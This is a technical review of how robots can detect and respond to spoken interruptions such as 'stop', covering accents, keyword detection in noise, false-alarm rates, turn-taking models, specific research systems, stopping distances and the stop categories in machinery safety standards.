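People generally chose the most specific request they could. The estimated chance of an open request such as "Huh?" was 39% in favourable conditions, 78% when noise interfered and 76% when the listener was busy with something else. If a request failed to clear up the problem, the next one was usually more specific, and the chance of an open request fell below 20%. The request and the answer together took about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

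This suggests a policy that a robot can follow in different languages. If it heard "not" but missed the rest, it should ask "Not what?" rather than "Sorry?", which makes the person repeat everything. If that fails, it should offer an interpretation, phrased positively because the person will probably answer "yes" or "no". The evidence comes from conversations between people, and Dingemanse and colleagues didn't study how people tell each other to stop.

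*Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* (2013) reports that "huh?" has roughly the same form in 31 languages. Someone who says it just after the robot has spoken probably wants to hear the sentence again, so the robot doesn't need to stop its arm.

### Accents and second languages

Many people will interrupt a robot in a language that isn't their first. A Spanish speaker may pronounce "stop" as something like "estop", a Japanese speaker may say *sutoppu*, and a German speaker may start "wait" with a "v". A person would understand all of these, but a detector trained on native English might not recognize them.

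Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Voice Command Recognition for Explicit Intent Elicitation in Collaborative Object Transportation Tasks*, measured how accent affects the recognition of short commands. Ten volunteers whose first language was not English, five of them Spanish, read single-word commands in a quiet room. They rated their own spoken English at 4.88 out of 7 on average. Seven versions of the recogniser got between 93.14% and 95.63% of the commands right, compared with between 95.19% and 98.14% on test recordings from their training dataset. The drop was only two to three percentage points, but a dinner table is noisier than the test room, and people who interrupt usually speak spontaneously.

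The commands included "stop" and "no", but the paper gives no results for individual words. Its best score works out at 14 mistakes in 320 recordings, and 40 of those recordings were of "stop". The recogniser would have missed one or two of these 40 if the mistakes were spread evenly across the commands, or about a third if every mistake was on "stop". The version with the best score had no category for background noise or unknown speech, so it had to match whatever it heard to one of eight commands or reject it for low confidence. That could produce many false positives in a room full of conversation.

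Another 23 volunteers helped a humanoid robot carry an aluminium bar through a maze, and told it which way to go at each junction. Each tried three methods: force on the bar alone, force plus three buttons on the handle, and force plus the spoken commands "go", "left" and "right". The buttons had no noticeable delay and made no recognition mistakes, but 20 of the 23 volunteers preferred the voice system. Voice also scored higher than the buttons on every aspect of the interaction that the volunteers rated.

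People therefore seem willing to accept some delay and a few errors if they can speak to the robot. But Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu asked them about choosing a route, where a misheard "left" causes a detour. Nobody had to stop the robot by voice, so the result is no reason to remove a stop button.

More recent tests cover other accents but use longer stretches of speech. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, compared five recognisers on English from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese, looking at disfluencies as well as accuracy. Disfluencies matter here because they often include "no" and "wait". A recogniser that shortens "take the glass, no, wait, the basket" to "take the basket" may preserve the new instruction, but it deletes the evidence that the person interrupted.

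Masykar, Nurrahmi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing single commands. They had 27 Indonesian speakers read 27 English words, each inside a sentence, to Google Voice Typing and Macintosh Dictation. Surrounding words can help a recogniser guess an unclear one, but a shouted "wait!" has none, so good results on a test like this would not show whether a robot would recognise the shout.

### Adding a language

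To prepare a robot for a new language, a team should first record people interrupting a moving robot. The hidden-operator method from the SCOUT experiments suits this because it needs no recogniser for the language. The recordings should include what people said and did next, so that native speakers can label each interruption as a halt, pause, abort or step correction. A translated word list would miss polite and regional forms, as well as words that nobody thought to translate.

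The speakers should include non-native speakers of the language. Tabibian's *Design and implementation of the voice command recognition and the sound source* describes a robot whose developers collected ten English commands from Persian speakers. Recordings of fixed commands capture accent but not word choice, which may also differ between native and non-native speakers. VentureBeat's *Research shows non-native English speakers struggle with voice assistants* describes a University College Dublin study that found that native and non-native users' commands to Google Assistant differed in wording and style.

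The team then needs a list of the interruption words that also occur in ordinary talk. It can search recordings for each candidate word and count how often the word turns up per hour when nobody is interrupting. The search should cover every language spoken near the robot, as well as the robot's own phrases. If a word like *para* comes up constantly, the team should still keep it, because people will shout it anyway and a robot that doesn't recognize it will carry on. The team can use stress, position or the words that follow to distinguish the command from the preposition.

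Native speakers should write the robot's questions from scratch, because translation can turn a harmless English question into one where a truth-based "yes" or "no" misleads the robot. Huang and colleagues wrote their question templates separately for each language for a similar reason. A simple check is to have several native speakers answer each question with one word, then say in a full sentence what they wanted the robot to do.

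Finally, native and non-native speakers should test the system with both real interruptions and ordinary talk that contains the collisions. A recogniser that caught all 40 recordings of "stop" in a test the size of the transport study could still have a true miss rate of about 7% at the 95% confidence level, and possibly higher because only ten people made the recordings. The team should report results for each word and each speaker, because missing all four of one person's recordings of "stop" would lower the average over all 320 recordings by little more than one percentage point.

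## Detecting an interruption in noise and among other people

A list of interrupting words is useful only if the robot can recognize those words in a noisy room and tell whether the speaker was addressing it.

### From sound to score

Lin, Xue and colleagues built a keyword detector that runs on a drone's own computer and listens for ten commands, including "stop" (*Normalise or condition?*, 2026). It turns sound into a decision in five steps.

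1. The software cuts the sound into slices 30 milliseconds long, starting a new slice every 10 milliseconds.
2. It measures how much energy each slice has in 40 frequency bands. Side by side, the slices form a picture of the sound over time. In "stop", the "s" shows up as a high-pitched hiss, followed by a tiny gap, a vowel and another gap.
3. Every 100 milliseconds, a small neural network takes in the last second of this picture and divides a total score of 1 among twelve options: the ten commands, "some other word" and "no speech".
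4. The software averages each option's scores over three successive results.
5. If a command's average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.7, twice in a row, the detector fires. It then ignores the same word for one second, so that a single "stop" doesn't count twice.

Averaging keeps brief noises from triggering the detector. If a dropped fork gives "stop" a score of 0.9 in one result, with 0.1 before and after it, the average never rises above 0.37 and the detector doesn't fire. A spoken "stop" that scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 averages 0.87 twice in a row, so the detector fires. Averaging adds a delay of about 200 milliseconds. The smaller version of the network and its preprocessing need only about 3 milliseconds of computing per result, so a faster processor would hardly speed up the stop.

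The network's score depends only on the sound, not on how rarely people say "stop", so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that someone said it.

### What the threshold trades away

Lowering the detector's threshold helps it catch quiet and slurred commands, but also makes it respond more often to clattering cutlery. The share of missed commands therefore means little without the number of false alarms at the same threshold. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) adjusted each detector until it produced 0.1 false alarms an hour, then counted the keywords it missed. On recordings from smart speakers in everyday use, the basic version missed 7.5% and the best missed 5.5%.

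Lin and colleagues found that a detector that scores better on short test clips can perform worse in use. Subtracting the steady background noise before passing the sound to the network raised average accuracy on the clips from 81.2% to 83.2%. But when they played hours of speech-free rotor noise, the detector with subtraction gave 7.7 false alarms an hour at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 0.8 without it. The subtraction had removed the loudness information that helps distinguish a faint word from no word.

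Each version's threshold was then set to allow one false alarm an hour. When commands were as strong as the noise, the version with subtraction caught 75.3% of them and the plain version caught 84.2%. A third version kept the original sound and gave the network the noise level as a separate input. It did about as well as the plain version at this noise level, but when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, it caught 59.7% of commands, eight percentage points more than the plain version.

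### Transcripts and raw audio

Other tools capture more of the sentence than a keyword detector but have weaknesses of their own.

| Tool | What the robot gets | Main weakness for interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector | A score for each listed word, soon after someone says it | No information about any other words |
| Speech recogniser | A transcript of the whole sentence | Usually slower, and the transcript leaves out tone of voice |
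| Language model that takes raw audio | A reply or a chosen action | Needs a powerful computer or a network connection |

Recognisers can also add words. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four of them on eight collections of difficult speech, including noisy, accented and spontaneous speech and speech from people with impairments. The recognisers scored similarly on standard benchmarks, but on these collections they differed widely in accuracy and in their tendency to hallucinate, or write text that nobody spoke. If the invented text contains "stop", the robot has a false positive that looks clear in the transcript.

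Models that take raw audio need no transcript, so they avoid transcription errors on short commands. For this reason, Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, chose one for a wheelchair-mounted arm. They did not compare it with a speech recogniser, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Such a model could in principle also tell a shriek from a mild objection.

A robot can use more than one tool. A keyword detector can stop the arm while a recogniser or an audio model works out what the person wanted.

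### What makes a command hard to hear

A robot's own noise depends on how it is built. According to *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026), the usual sources on wheeled robots and arms are motors, fans, drivetrains and rolling parts. Legged robots also make footstep noise, which varies with the floor. A detector that works well on a humanoid in a carpeted laboratory may therefore do worse in a tiled kitchen.

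Training a detector on noise like the robot's own greatly reduces false detections. Lin and colleagues trained one version of their detector on clean speech only. It classified 98% of clean clips correctly, but it also detected a command in every clip of rotor noise without speech. After training with noise from a different drone, it made this mistake in 3.6% of clips. A team building a table-clearing robot should record the arm lifting, reaching and gripping at several speeds, and mix those sounds into the training data.

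Changes in the noise can be as troublesome as the noise itself. The versions that tracked background noise estimated it from the previous two seconds. If the motors sped up just before a command, most of these versions lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy until the estimate caught up. An arm's noise also changes when the arm starts to move, which is when someone may notice that it is reaching for the wrong glass. Lin and colleagues suggest resetting the estimate whenever the noise level jumps.

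As a person moves away from the robot, their voice gets quieter at its microphone, but the noise from its motors doesn't. In the open, a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so it is about 18 decibels quieter from four metres away than from half a metre. Indoors, echoes from the walls and the table also reach the microphone slightly late and can fill the tiny gaps in "stop" that help distinguish it from other words.

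The robot's microphone picks up the robot's voice from a nearby loudspeaker. Echo cancellation estimates how that speech will sound at the microphone and subtracts the estimate from the recorded signal, but some of the speech can remain. Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, avoided the problem by giving participants headsets, which people at dinner are unlikely to wear.

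Keeping interrupting words out of the robot's speech also helps. The robot in Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025), *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, stopped talking if it heard its name, Luna, while it was speaking. The researchers told the language model that wrote its lines never to use that name. A table-clearing robot could similarly ask "Leave the glass?" instead of "Shall I stop?"

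People who shout a command also raise their pitch and stretch their vowels, and a very loud voice can overload the microphone. Even calm people speak differently in noisy places (the Lombard effect). Lin and colleagues did not test this, because they added noise to ordinary recordings of speech. Saladukha and colleagues played recorded keywords at different volumes, which isn't the same as having someone shout them. The error rates in these studies may therefore be a poor guide to how well a robot would recognise "stop!" shouted by someone who has just seen its arm swing towards a child.

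Similar-sounding words can be mistaken for commands even when the detector picks up every sound. "Top" differs from "stop" by one consonant, and "weight" sounds identical to "wait". Accents and words from other languages create more chances for confusion. In Lin and colleagues' tests, 4 to 7 of every 100 words outside the command list set off the detector. That rate covers all ten commands, so the rate for "stop" alone would be lower, but a dinner conversation can easily contain a hundred words a minute.

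### Error rates at different noise levels

Engineers describe noise with the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else. At 0 decibels the two are equal. At 10 decibels the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at −10 decibels it is one tenth as powerful.

The table combines three sets of measurements. The drone figures are for the most accurate version of Lin and colleagues' detector, which had to choose among twelve options. The smart-speaker figures come from Saladukha and colleagues' laboratory tests, with noise from sources such as a kitchen, a street and a vacuum cleaner. The last column, from *The Talking Robot* (2026), gives the share of characters that Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, got wrong in synthetic speech.

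| Signal-to-noise ratio | Drone detector: wrong answers | Smart speaker, one microphone: missed keywords | Smart speaker, noise cancelling: missed keywords | Whisper: character errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 dB | 40.9% | 71.2% | 2.8% | – |
| −10 dB | 23.1% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 89.2% |
| −5 dB | 14.3% | – | – | 64.5% |
| 0 dB | 10.1% | – | – | 35.8% |
| 5 dB | 7.6% | – | – | 7.6% |
| 10 dB | 6.3% | – | – | 5.4% |
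| No added noise | 4.6% | – | – | 0.1% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the words, noises and measures differ. Still, Whisper gets worse abruptly between 5 and 0 decibels, while the drone detector gets worse more gradually. The detector has an easier job, since it chooses from a short list and its training included rotor noise. These results are a good reason not to rely on a general recogniser alone to detect "stop" on a noisy robot.

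Noise cancelling produced the most striking improvement, but it has a drawback for interruptions. Saladukha and colleagues' method compares several microphones, treats any sound from more than a second before the keyword as noise, and suppresses whatever comes from that direction. It could therefore suppress the voice of someone who has been chatting from the same chair for ten minutes and then says "stop". On the recordings from everyday use, the basic detector missed 8.8% of keywords with the noise-cancelled sound alone, compared with 7.5% with the ordinary microphone. The version that used both missed only 5.5%.

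A robot quieter than a drone may lose little speech recognition accuracy by moving when the person is at conversational distance. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports a test in which one person spoke to a robot called Teleco from about a metre away. The recogniser got 6.71% of characters wrong whether the robot was still or rotating back and forth, and 7.18% wrong with loud background noise from loudspeakers. With a hand-held microphone and no robot, it got 7.87% wrong. A test with one person can't establish a general error rate, and a team should measure the signal-to-noise ratio at its own robot's microphone before relying on anyone else's figures.

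### Why most detected stops may be false

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it fires, because people rarely need to stop a robot. Suppose a robot works eight hours a day and its detector produces 0.5 false alarms an hour, or four a day. If people say "stop" to it twice a day and the detector catches 95% of these, it catches 1.9 a day on average. Only about a third of the 5.9 stops it detects each day are real.

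The calculation depends on the false-alarm rate and on how often people interrupt. The 95% detection rate stays the same in every row below.

| False alarms an hour | Real stops a day | False alarms in 8 hours | Real stops detected | Share of detected stops that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 19 | 83% |
| 13 | 2 | 104 | 1.9 | 2% |

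Saladukha and colleagues set the rate of 0.1 an hour for their smart speakers. That rate may be hard to match with "stop", because a manufacturer can choose a long and unusual wake phrase, but people will shout "stop" regardless.

The rate of 13 false alarms an hour comes from Lin and colleagues' tests with real recordings of a flying drone and sounds such as knocks, footsteps, alarms and traffic. It was the lowest rate any version achieved on those sounds, although the same version fired only 0.5 times an hour on rotor noise alone. Without special training on such sounds, the detectors fired about 25 to 50 times an hour. A false-alarm rate measured in a room with only a humming robot is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a noisy dinner time.

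Raising the threshold would make a larger share of the detected stops real, but the robot would miss more real ones. At 95% detection, it already misses one about every ten days. A less risky improvement is to act on "stop" only when the robot is moving or about to move. If it does so for two of the eight hours, and false alarms are spread evenly, only one of the four daily false alarms would interrupt anything. About two-thirds of the stops it acts on would then be real. If the robot hears "stop" just before a movement, it still must not start.

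### Words meant for someone else

A detector can recognize a word correctly and still produce a false positive if the speaker isn't addressing the robot. A guest might say "stop, that's plenty" to someone pouring wine, or tell a story in which "the policeman shouted stop". A character on television might say "stop", or someone might mutter "no, no" over a crossword. Improving word recognition would make these false positives more likely.

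Lin and colleagues played recordings of people reading aloud near the drone. Most versions of the detector fired more than 100 times an hour. Some recordings contained real command words, so not every firing was a mishearing, but nobody was talking to the drone. Adding overlapping speech and other sounds to the training data reduced one small version's rate from 119 to 51 an hour. Lin and colleagues conclude that a wake word would help more than further changes to how the detector processes sound.

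A wake word, such as the robot's name, works well for requests that can wait, like "bring me the bread". But someone who sees a glass tipping will probably shout "stop!" without saying the name first. A sensible compromise is to require the name for new tasks but not for "stop", as Xiao and Cossovich did with their wheelchair arm.

To judge whom a person is addressing, the robot can combine several clues. Marge and colleagues recommend using the fact that people convey the same message through words, tone, gaze, posture and gestures. If someone faces the robot and points at the glass, "no" is more likely to be meant for the robot. If a voice always comes from the television's corner, the robot can give it less weight. A transcript also helps, because "he told me to stop" is a report and "stop!" alone probably isn't.

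These clues are safer for deciding what to do after a stop than for deciding whether to stop. Suppose people face the robot for 80% of real stops and 20% of false alarms. In the example with four false alarms a day, ignoring every "stop" from someone who looks away would raise the share of detected stops that are real from 32% to about 66%. But it would also reduce the share of real stops that the robot obeys from 95% to 76%. People in danger often look at the danger instead of the robot, so the robot could ignore some of the most urgent stops.

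The addressee may not matter. If a parent shouts "stop!" at a child who is reaching under the robot's arm, the robot should stop too.

### Backchannels and turn-taking

When a robot talks, people make small sounds such as "mm-hm" and "yeah" to show that they are listening. A robot that treats these backchannels as interruptions will keep falling silent. Skantze and Irfan also mention coughs and outside noise as causes of false alarms. Some systems avoid them by not listening while the robot speaks, but then a robot that moves while it talks would miss a real "stop".

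Skantze and Irfan used a turn-taking model, a neural network that predicts who will be speaking next. It takes in the last 30 seconds of audio, with the person and the robot on separate channels, and makes one prediction for the next 0.6 seconds and another for 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead.

Suppose the robot is describing a film and the person says "yeah". The model predicts that the person will be speaking in the next 0.6 seconds but that the robot will be speaking after that, so the robot carries on. If the person starts to say "oh, that is really cool", the model predicts that the person will be speaking in both periods, and the robot stops after its current word. The model can distinguish the two cases as the person starts to speak, without waiting for a transcript.

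In the experiment, 39 people each talked to this system and to a simpler one for seven minutes. The simpler system waited for a fixed period of silence and couldn't be interrupted. The robot interrupted people in 6.9% of its turns with the turn-taking model, compared with 16.6% without it. Skantze and Irfan did not report how accurately the robot recognised when people interrupted it.

The model could misclassify the shortest interruptions. It separates backchannels from attempts to take over the conversation partly by predicting how long the person will speak, and "stop" is as short as "yeah". It might therefore treat someone who says "stop" and then waits as a listener. It was also trained on about 1,000 hours of telephone conversations, which include no interruptions of a moving robot arm. A robot could use the model to avoid reacting to "mm-hm" but let a detected "stop" override it.

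### Four types of interruption

Cao and colleagues took this approach with a tabletop robot that talked with 21 people. The two tasks were choosing items for surviving in a desert and preparing a short talk about capital punishment. To provoke interruptions, the researchers had the robot argue with people and sometimes talk for about a minute. People interrupted it 121 times in 207 minutes.

The researchers sorted these interruptions into four types and gave the robot a response to each.

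| Type | Example | Number | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "That's a good idea" | 18 | Carry on, after a brief acknowledgement if the person said more than two words |
| Assistance | Suggesting a jackknife | 2 | Acknowledge it and carry on |
| Clarification | "What percent?" | 9 | Answer, then carry on |
| Disruptive interruption | "Luna, we don't have time" | 92 | Give way, sometimes after a short summary |

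A language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the type from a transcript of the conversation and the time since the robot had started speaking. If the robot heard "Luna" or "stop" while it was speaking, it stopped immediately, before any classification. The model's instructions also required it to classify anything containing either word as disruptive.

Cao and colleagues report that the system correctly classified the intention behind 88.78% of 98 interruptions, but the rule handled 43 of these without using the language model. The model classified the other 55 and got 44 (80%) right. The rule also depended on the recogniser, which missed "Luna" or "stop" in 4 of the 47 interruptions that contained them.

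The robot responded successfully to 104 of 111 interruptions (93.69%). This excludes five that it missed when its speech-to-text service lagged for 35 seconds, probably because of a network error. Including them would lower the rate to about 90%. "Stop" should not depend on a remote service, because a robot arm could do a lot of damage during a 35-second delay.

A robot that always gave way would have handled 84.68% of the 111 interruptions correctly, according to Cao and colleagues. Classifying people's intentions raised that figure by nine percentage points, mostly by letting the robot continue when people were agreeing with it. For a robot holding a knife, always giving way might well be better.

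This robot talked and moved its head but did not handle objects, and some of its behaviors that work well in conversation would be dangerous in a robot arm. It ignored most interruptions when it had less than two seconds of speech left, but an arm in the last two seconds of a movement may be about to release a glass over the floor. If someone interrupted within five seconds of the robot starting to speak, it could answer "Let me finish my thought". If an arm gave the same answer and kept moving, that would be a false negative, even though the robot had understood the request.

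The rule about "stop" transfers better, because it errs on the side of stopping. It would also react to "don't stop" and to a story about a bus stop, so a moving robot needs a way to recover from unnecessary stops. Some participants disliked saying "stop" or the robot's name because they thought it sounded rude. A detector that accepts only those words would miss interruptions from people who avoid them. It would also miss the seven occasions when someone opened their mouth to interrupt but made no sound.

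### VoiceGuard's local stop

Xiao and Cossovich applied a similar rule to a robot that moves objects. Their system, VoiceGuard, controls a small arm beside a wheelchair tray and is meant for people who may be unable to push the arm away. A detector on a nearby laptop constantly monitors the audio for "stop" and "pause". When it detects either word, it sends a signal directly to the arm's controller, without using the network or a language model.

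Other requests go through more steps. After the user says "Hey Rudi", the system starts sending audio to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model that accepts raw sound. The model turns the request into a structured form that names details such as the object and its destination. "Bring the cup up so I can drink" becomes a request to move the cup to the user's mouth. If the user says "bring that", the model should ask which object they mean, and it should produce no request when the user is speaking to a caregiver.

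Before the arm moves, ordinary software checks that the form is correctly formatted, that the object and destination are clear, and that the robot has a trained skill for the task. It also checks that the object is visible, that no interruption is in force, and that the movement stays within limits on speed and reach. A vision-language-action model receives one of the fixed instructions it was trained on only if every check passes. The language model can therefore propose a movement but can't start one by itself.

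Xiao and Cossovich tested the parts separately. The system handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly. Forty of the commands were different ways of making four supported requests, and the other 20 were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and missed grasps caused most of the failures. In 20 further trials, someone said "stop" as the arm approached its target, and the arm stopped every time. The median delay from the end of the word to the last movement of any joint was 210 milliseconds.

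The delay is impressively short, although the arm keeps moving while the person says the word. The perfect score is hard to interpret because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A detector with a very low threshold could catch 20 out of 20 but also stop the arm every time someone put down a cup. The paper also omits the threshold, the noise level and the range of delays, and it describes no trials of "pause". Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

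One author spoke all 60 routing commands, and the paper doesn't say which five failed. The system might have mishandled a few unclear requests or, more worryingly, treated a remark to a caregiver as a command. A study with wheelchair users was still awaiting ethics approval.

The design also misses most interruptions. If the user says "no, not that" without first saying "Hey Rudi", the local detector recognizes neither of its words and the language model receives no audio. This follows from a reasonable decision to keep private conversations off the network. The local detector could also recognize "no" and "wait", and any detected interruption could open the connection for a few seconds. The arm could then stop locally while the model received the rest of the sentence, but there would be more false alarms and private speech would sometimes be sent to the model.

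### "STOP" until "OKAY"

Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, used a full speech recogniser to stop an industrial arm. Their software sends live audio to AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service. If the returned text contains "STOP", the arm stops immediately, bypassing the planner, and stays still until the user says "OKAY". This is a halt in the strict sense, because the robot can't resume on its own.

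The arm took an average of 1.41 seconds to stop, nearly seven times VoiceGuard's median of 210 milliseconds. The comparison is rough, because Sangchai and colleagues don't say whether they timed the delay from the start or the end of the word. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel about 35 centimetres in 1.41 seconds, enough to carry a wine glass off the edge of a table, and about 5 centimetres in 210 milliseconds.

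In the recognition test, three people each said "stop" once, and the system recognised it every time. Sangchai and colleagues don't say how many trials the average delay is based on, and they report no false-alarm rate and no test in noise. The transcription service also removes disfluencies, so it may remove a "no, wait".

"Okay" is a risky word for releasing a halt because people say it so often, and Cao and colleagues list it as an example of a backchannel. After an arm has frozen above a child's hand, a parent might well ask "okay, are you hurt?", and a system that responds to the word alone would start moving again. A button or a rarer phrase, such as the robot's name followed by "carry on", would be safer. The release phrase should also have a higher detection threshold than "stop", because a robot that misses it only stays still for longer.

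## Stopping safely before the meaning is known

A robot can start braking before it has worked out what an interruption means. If the table-clearing robot hears "no, not that" on its way to the sink, it can carry out any of the four readings more easily from a standstill than from a metre further on. A provisional stop is a controlled stop that the robot makes before choosing a reading.

### Why stopping first keeps the options open

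In a provisional stop, the arm slows to a stop along the path it was already following, then holds its position with its motors on and the gripper closed around the glass. The robot also keeps its plan and its progress in memory.

If the person wanted a halt, the arm only has to stay where it is. If they wanted a pause, the robot has already suspended the task and kept its place. An abort or a step correction needs more movement, but the robot can begin it once it knows where the glass should go. If nobody interrupted, the robot can carry on after losing a few seconds.

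Other first responses could cause harm or limit what the robot can do next. Lowering the glass could trap a hand under the arm, opening the gripper could break the glass, and deleting the plan would make it impossible to resume the task.

*VoicePilot* (2024) describes a feeding robot whose language model has to decide straight away how to interrupt a running program. After the user says "Hey Obi" and gives a command, the model can call one function to stop the program permanently or another to suspend it indefinitely. Suspending is the better default when the model is unsure, because the robot can still abandon a suspended program later but can't resume a permanently stopped one. The robot could also suspend the program without consulting the model.

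The stop command also has to skip ahead of any waiting commands. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a robot arm queues ordinary spoken commands, but "stop" travels on a separate high-priority channel and immediately triggers a planned stopping movement.

### How far the arm travels

The distance an arm travels before it comes to rest has two parts. During the delay before braking, it keeps moving at its original speed *v*, so in *t* seconds it covers *vt*. If it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v/a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total is:

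*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 0.5 metres a second, a robot travels 0.10 metres during a 0.2-second delay and 1.15 metres during a 2.3-second delay. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes half a second and adds 0.125 metres in both cases.

Saying the word also takes time. If "stop" takes 0.4 seconds and the robot reacts only after the word ends, the arm travels another 0.20 metres at this speed. The table includes that distance.

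| Speed | Delay after the word | During the word | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.125 m | 0.425 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.125 m | 0.825 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.3 s | 0.20 m | 1.15 m | 0.125 m | 1.475 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.031 m | 0.181 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 2.3 s | 0.10 m | 0.575 m | 0.031 m | 0.706 m |

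Even the shortest of these distances could be too long if a child's hand is 10 centimetres from the arm. The table also leaves out the time it takes someone to notice the danger and start speaking. A spoken stop can't replace sensors that detect the hand directly.

Engineers who use a measured delay in this formula need to check what it covers. For example, the 210 milliseconds that Xiao and Cossovich measured already include braking but not the time taken to say the word.

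Software can add a long delay before the brakes engage. The arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) stops when someone says *meomchwo*, Korean for "stop". Its software sends sound to a speech recogniser in one-second chunks. If the word ends early in a chunk, recognition may not begin for most of a second, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second would travel almost half a metre in that time.

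Harder braking would help much less than a shorter delay. At 0.5 metres per second, doubling the braking rate to 2 metres per second squared shortens the stopping distance by about 6 centimetres, while cutting the delay from 2.3 to 0.2 seconds shortens it by 1.05 metres. Harder braking is also more likely to spill the wine. Under steady braking, the surface of the wine tilts by about 6 degrees at 1 metre per second squared and about 27 degrees at 5 metres per second squared, not counting any sloshing. Moving more slowly near people shortens every part of the stopping distance, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

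### Interrupting a running model

A robot controlled by a large neural network may be unable to process "stop" while the network is producing movements. Liu and colleagues point out that many earlier systems had to finish the current action or round of computation before responding to a new request. Their system, VITA-E, avoids this by running two copies of the same model.

The active copy controls the humanoid while the standby copy listens. If someone asks a question, the standby copy answers and the robot keeps working. If someone asks for a different task, the standby copy interrupts the active one and takes control. If someone says "stop", the standby copy outputs a halt marker. The software then ends the active copy's movement loop and sends the robot a final halt command.

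That final command matters because the model plans movements in batches of 16 steps. The team recorded its demonstrations at 20 steps a second, so a batch lasts 0.8 seconds if the robot plays it back at the same rate. If the software only prevented new batches, an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second could travel up to 0.40 metres while finishing the current one. The halt command therefore has to cancel the remaining steps in the current batch.

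The humanoid succeeded in all 30 emergency-stop trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. It also stopped talking in all 30 trials in which someone interrupted it.

Liu and colleagues report that the robot took an average of 2.26 seconds over ten tests to begin a spoken reply, but they don't report how long it took to stop. Stopping may well be faster, because the model outputs the halt marker before the words of its answer.

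A provisional stop would have made the two failed task switches less serious, because the arm would have been still while the model answered in words instead of switching. But if the robot stopped whenever someone spoke, it would also stop for questions, which VITA-E is designed to avoid. A separate keyword detector could stop the arm for words like "stop", "wait" and "no", and leave other requests to the standby copy. It would not stop the arm for a change of task phrased as "get the toy instead".

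The training data also treated different meanings of an interruption as the same. The team asked a language model to write short interruptions, such as "Stop" and "Terminate", and varied replies to them. The suggested replies included promises to pause, end or abort the task, but all were paired with the same halt marker. The robot could therefore announce a pause when it had only stopped moving. The marker works well as a provisional stop, but another part of the system would still have to decide what the robot does next.

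Running a second copy also takes more computing power, and the arm still can't stop until the standby copy has interpreted the request.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The definitions below follow those of Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | What happens to the arm with the glass |
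|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to its motors at once | Off | Brakes clamp the joints, perhaps abruptly |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and then it cuts their power | Off | The arm slows smoothly, then brakes hold it |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest, and it keeps their power on | On | The arm slows smoothly, then its motors hold it |

A provisional stop is closest to category 2, because the robot may need to move again within a second or two. If the person turns out to want a halt, the robot can then cut the power as in category 1, provided its brakes can hold the arm and its gripper can hold the glass without power.

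If the power stays on, the arm may move unexpectedly. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains that in category 2, a safety-related part of the control system checks that the robot stays where it stopped. The paper also describes a version of category 1 in which the robot keeps to its planned path as it slows down. This helps at a crowded table, where an arm that drifts off its path could knock over the second glass.

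### Why a spoken "stop" is not an emergency stop

Several research robots have a spoken command that their developers call an emergency stop. In safety standards, the term has a much stricter meaning. ISO 13850, published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), applies to nearly all machines and sets these requirements:

- A single human action starts the emergency stop, through a "manually actuated control device".
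- It works at all times and overrides every other function, without hindering other protection such as the release of trapped people.
- It stays in force until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset doesn't start the machine.
- It stops dangerous movements without creating new hazards.
- Nobody has to consider the consequences before using it.

An emergency stop must end with the power off, so it has to be category 0 or 1. A risk assessment determines which, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard. The emergency stop supplements other protection and can't replace it.

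ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that under the 2025 edition the emergency stop has to end all hazardous functions of the machine, and its control system should normally reach performance level c. Performance levels rate the reliability of a safety function from a to e, and level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. The protective stop, triggered by devices such as light curtains, normally has to reach the stricter level d.

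The new edition also adds a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes. A normal stop should not accidentally drop the load. Most people who tell a robot to stop clearing the table want something like a normal stop.

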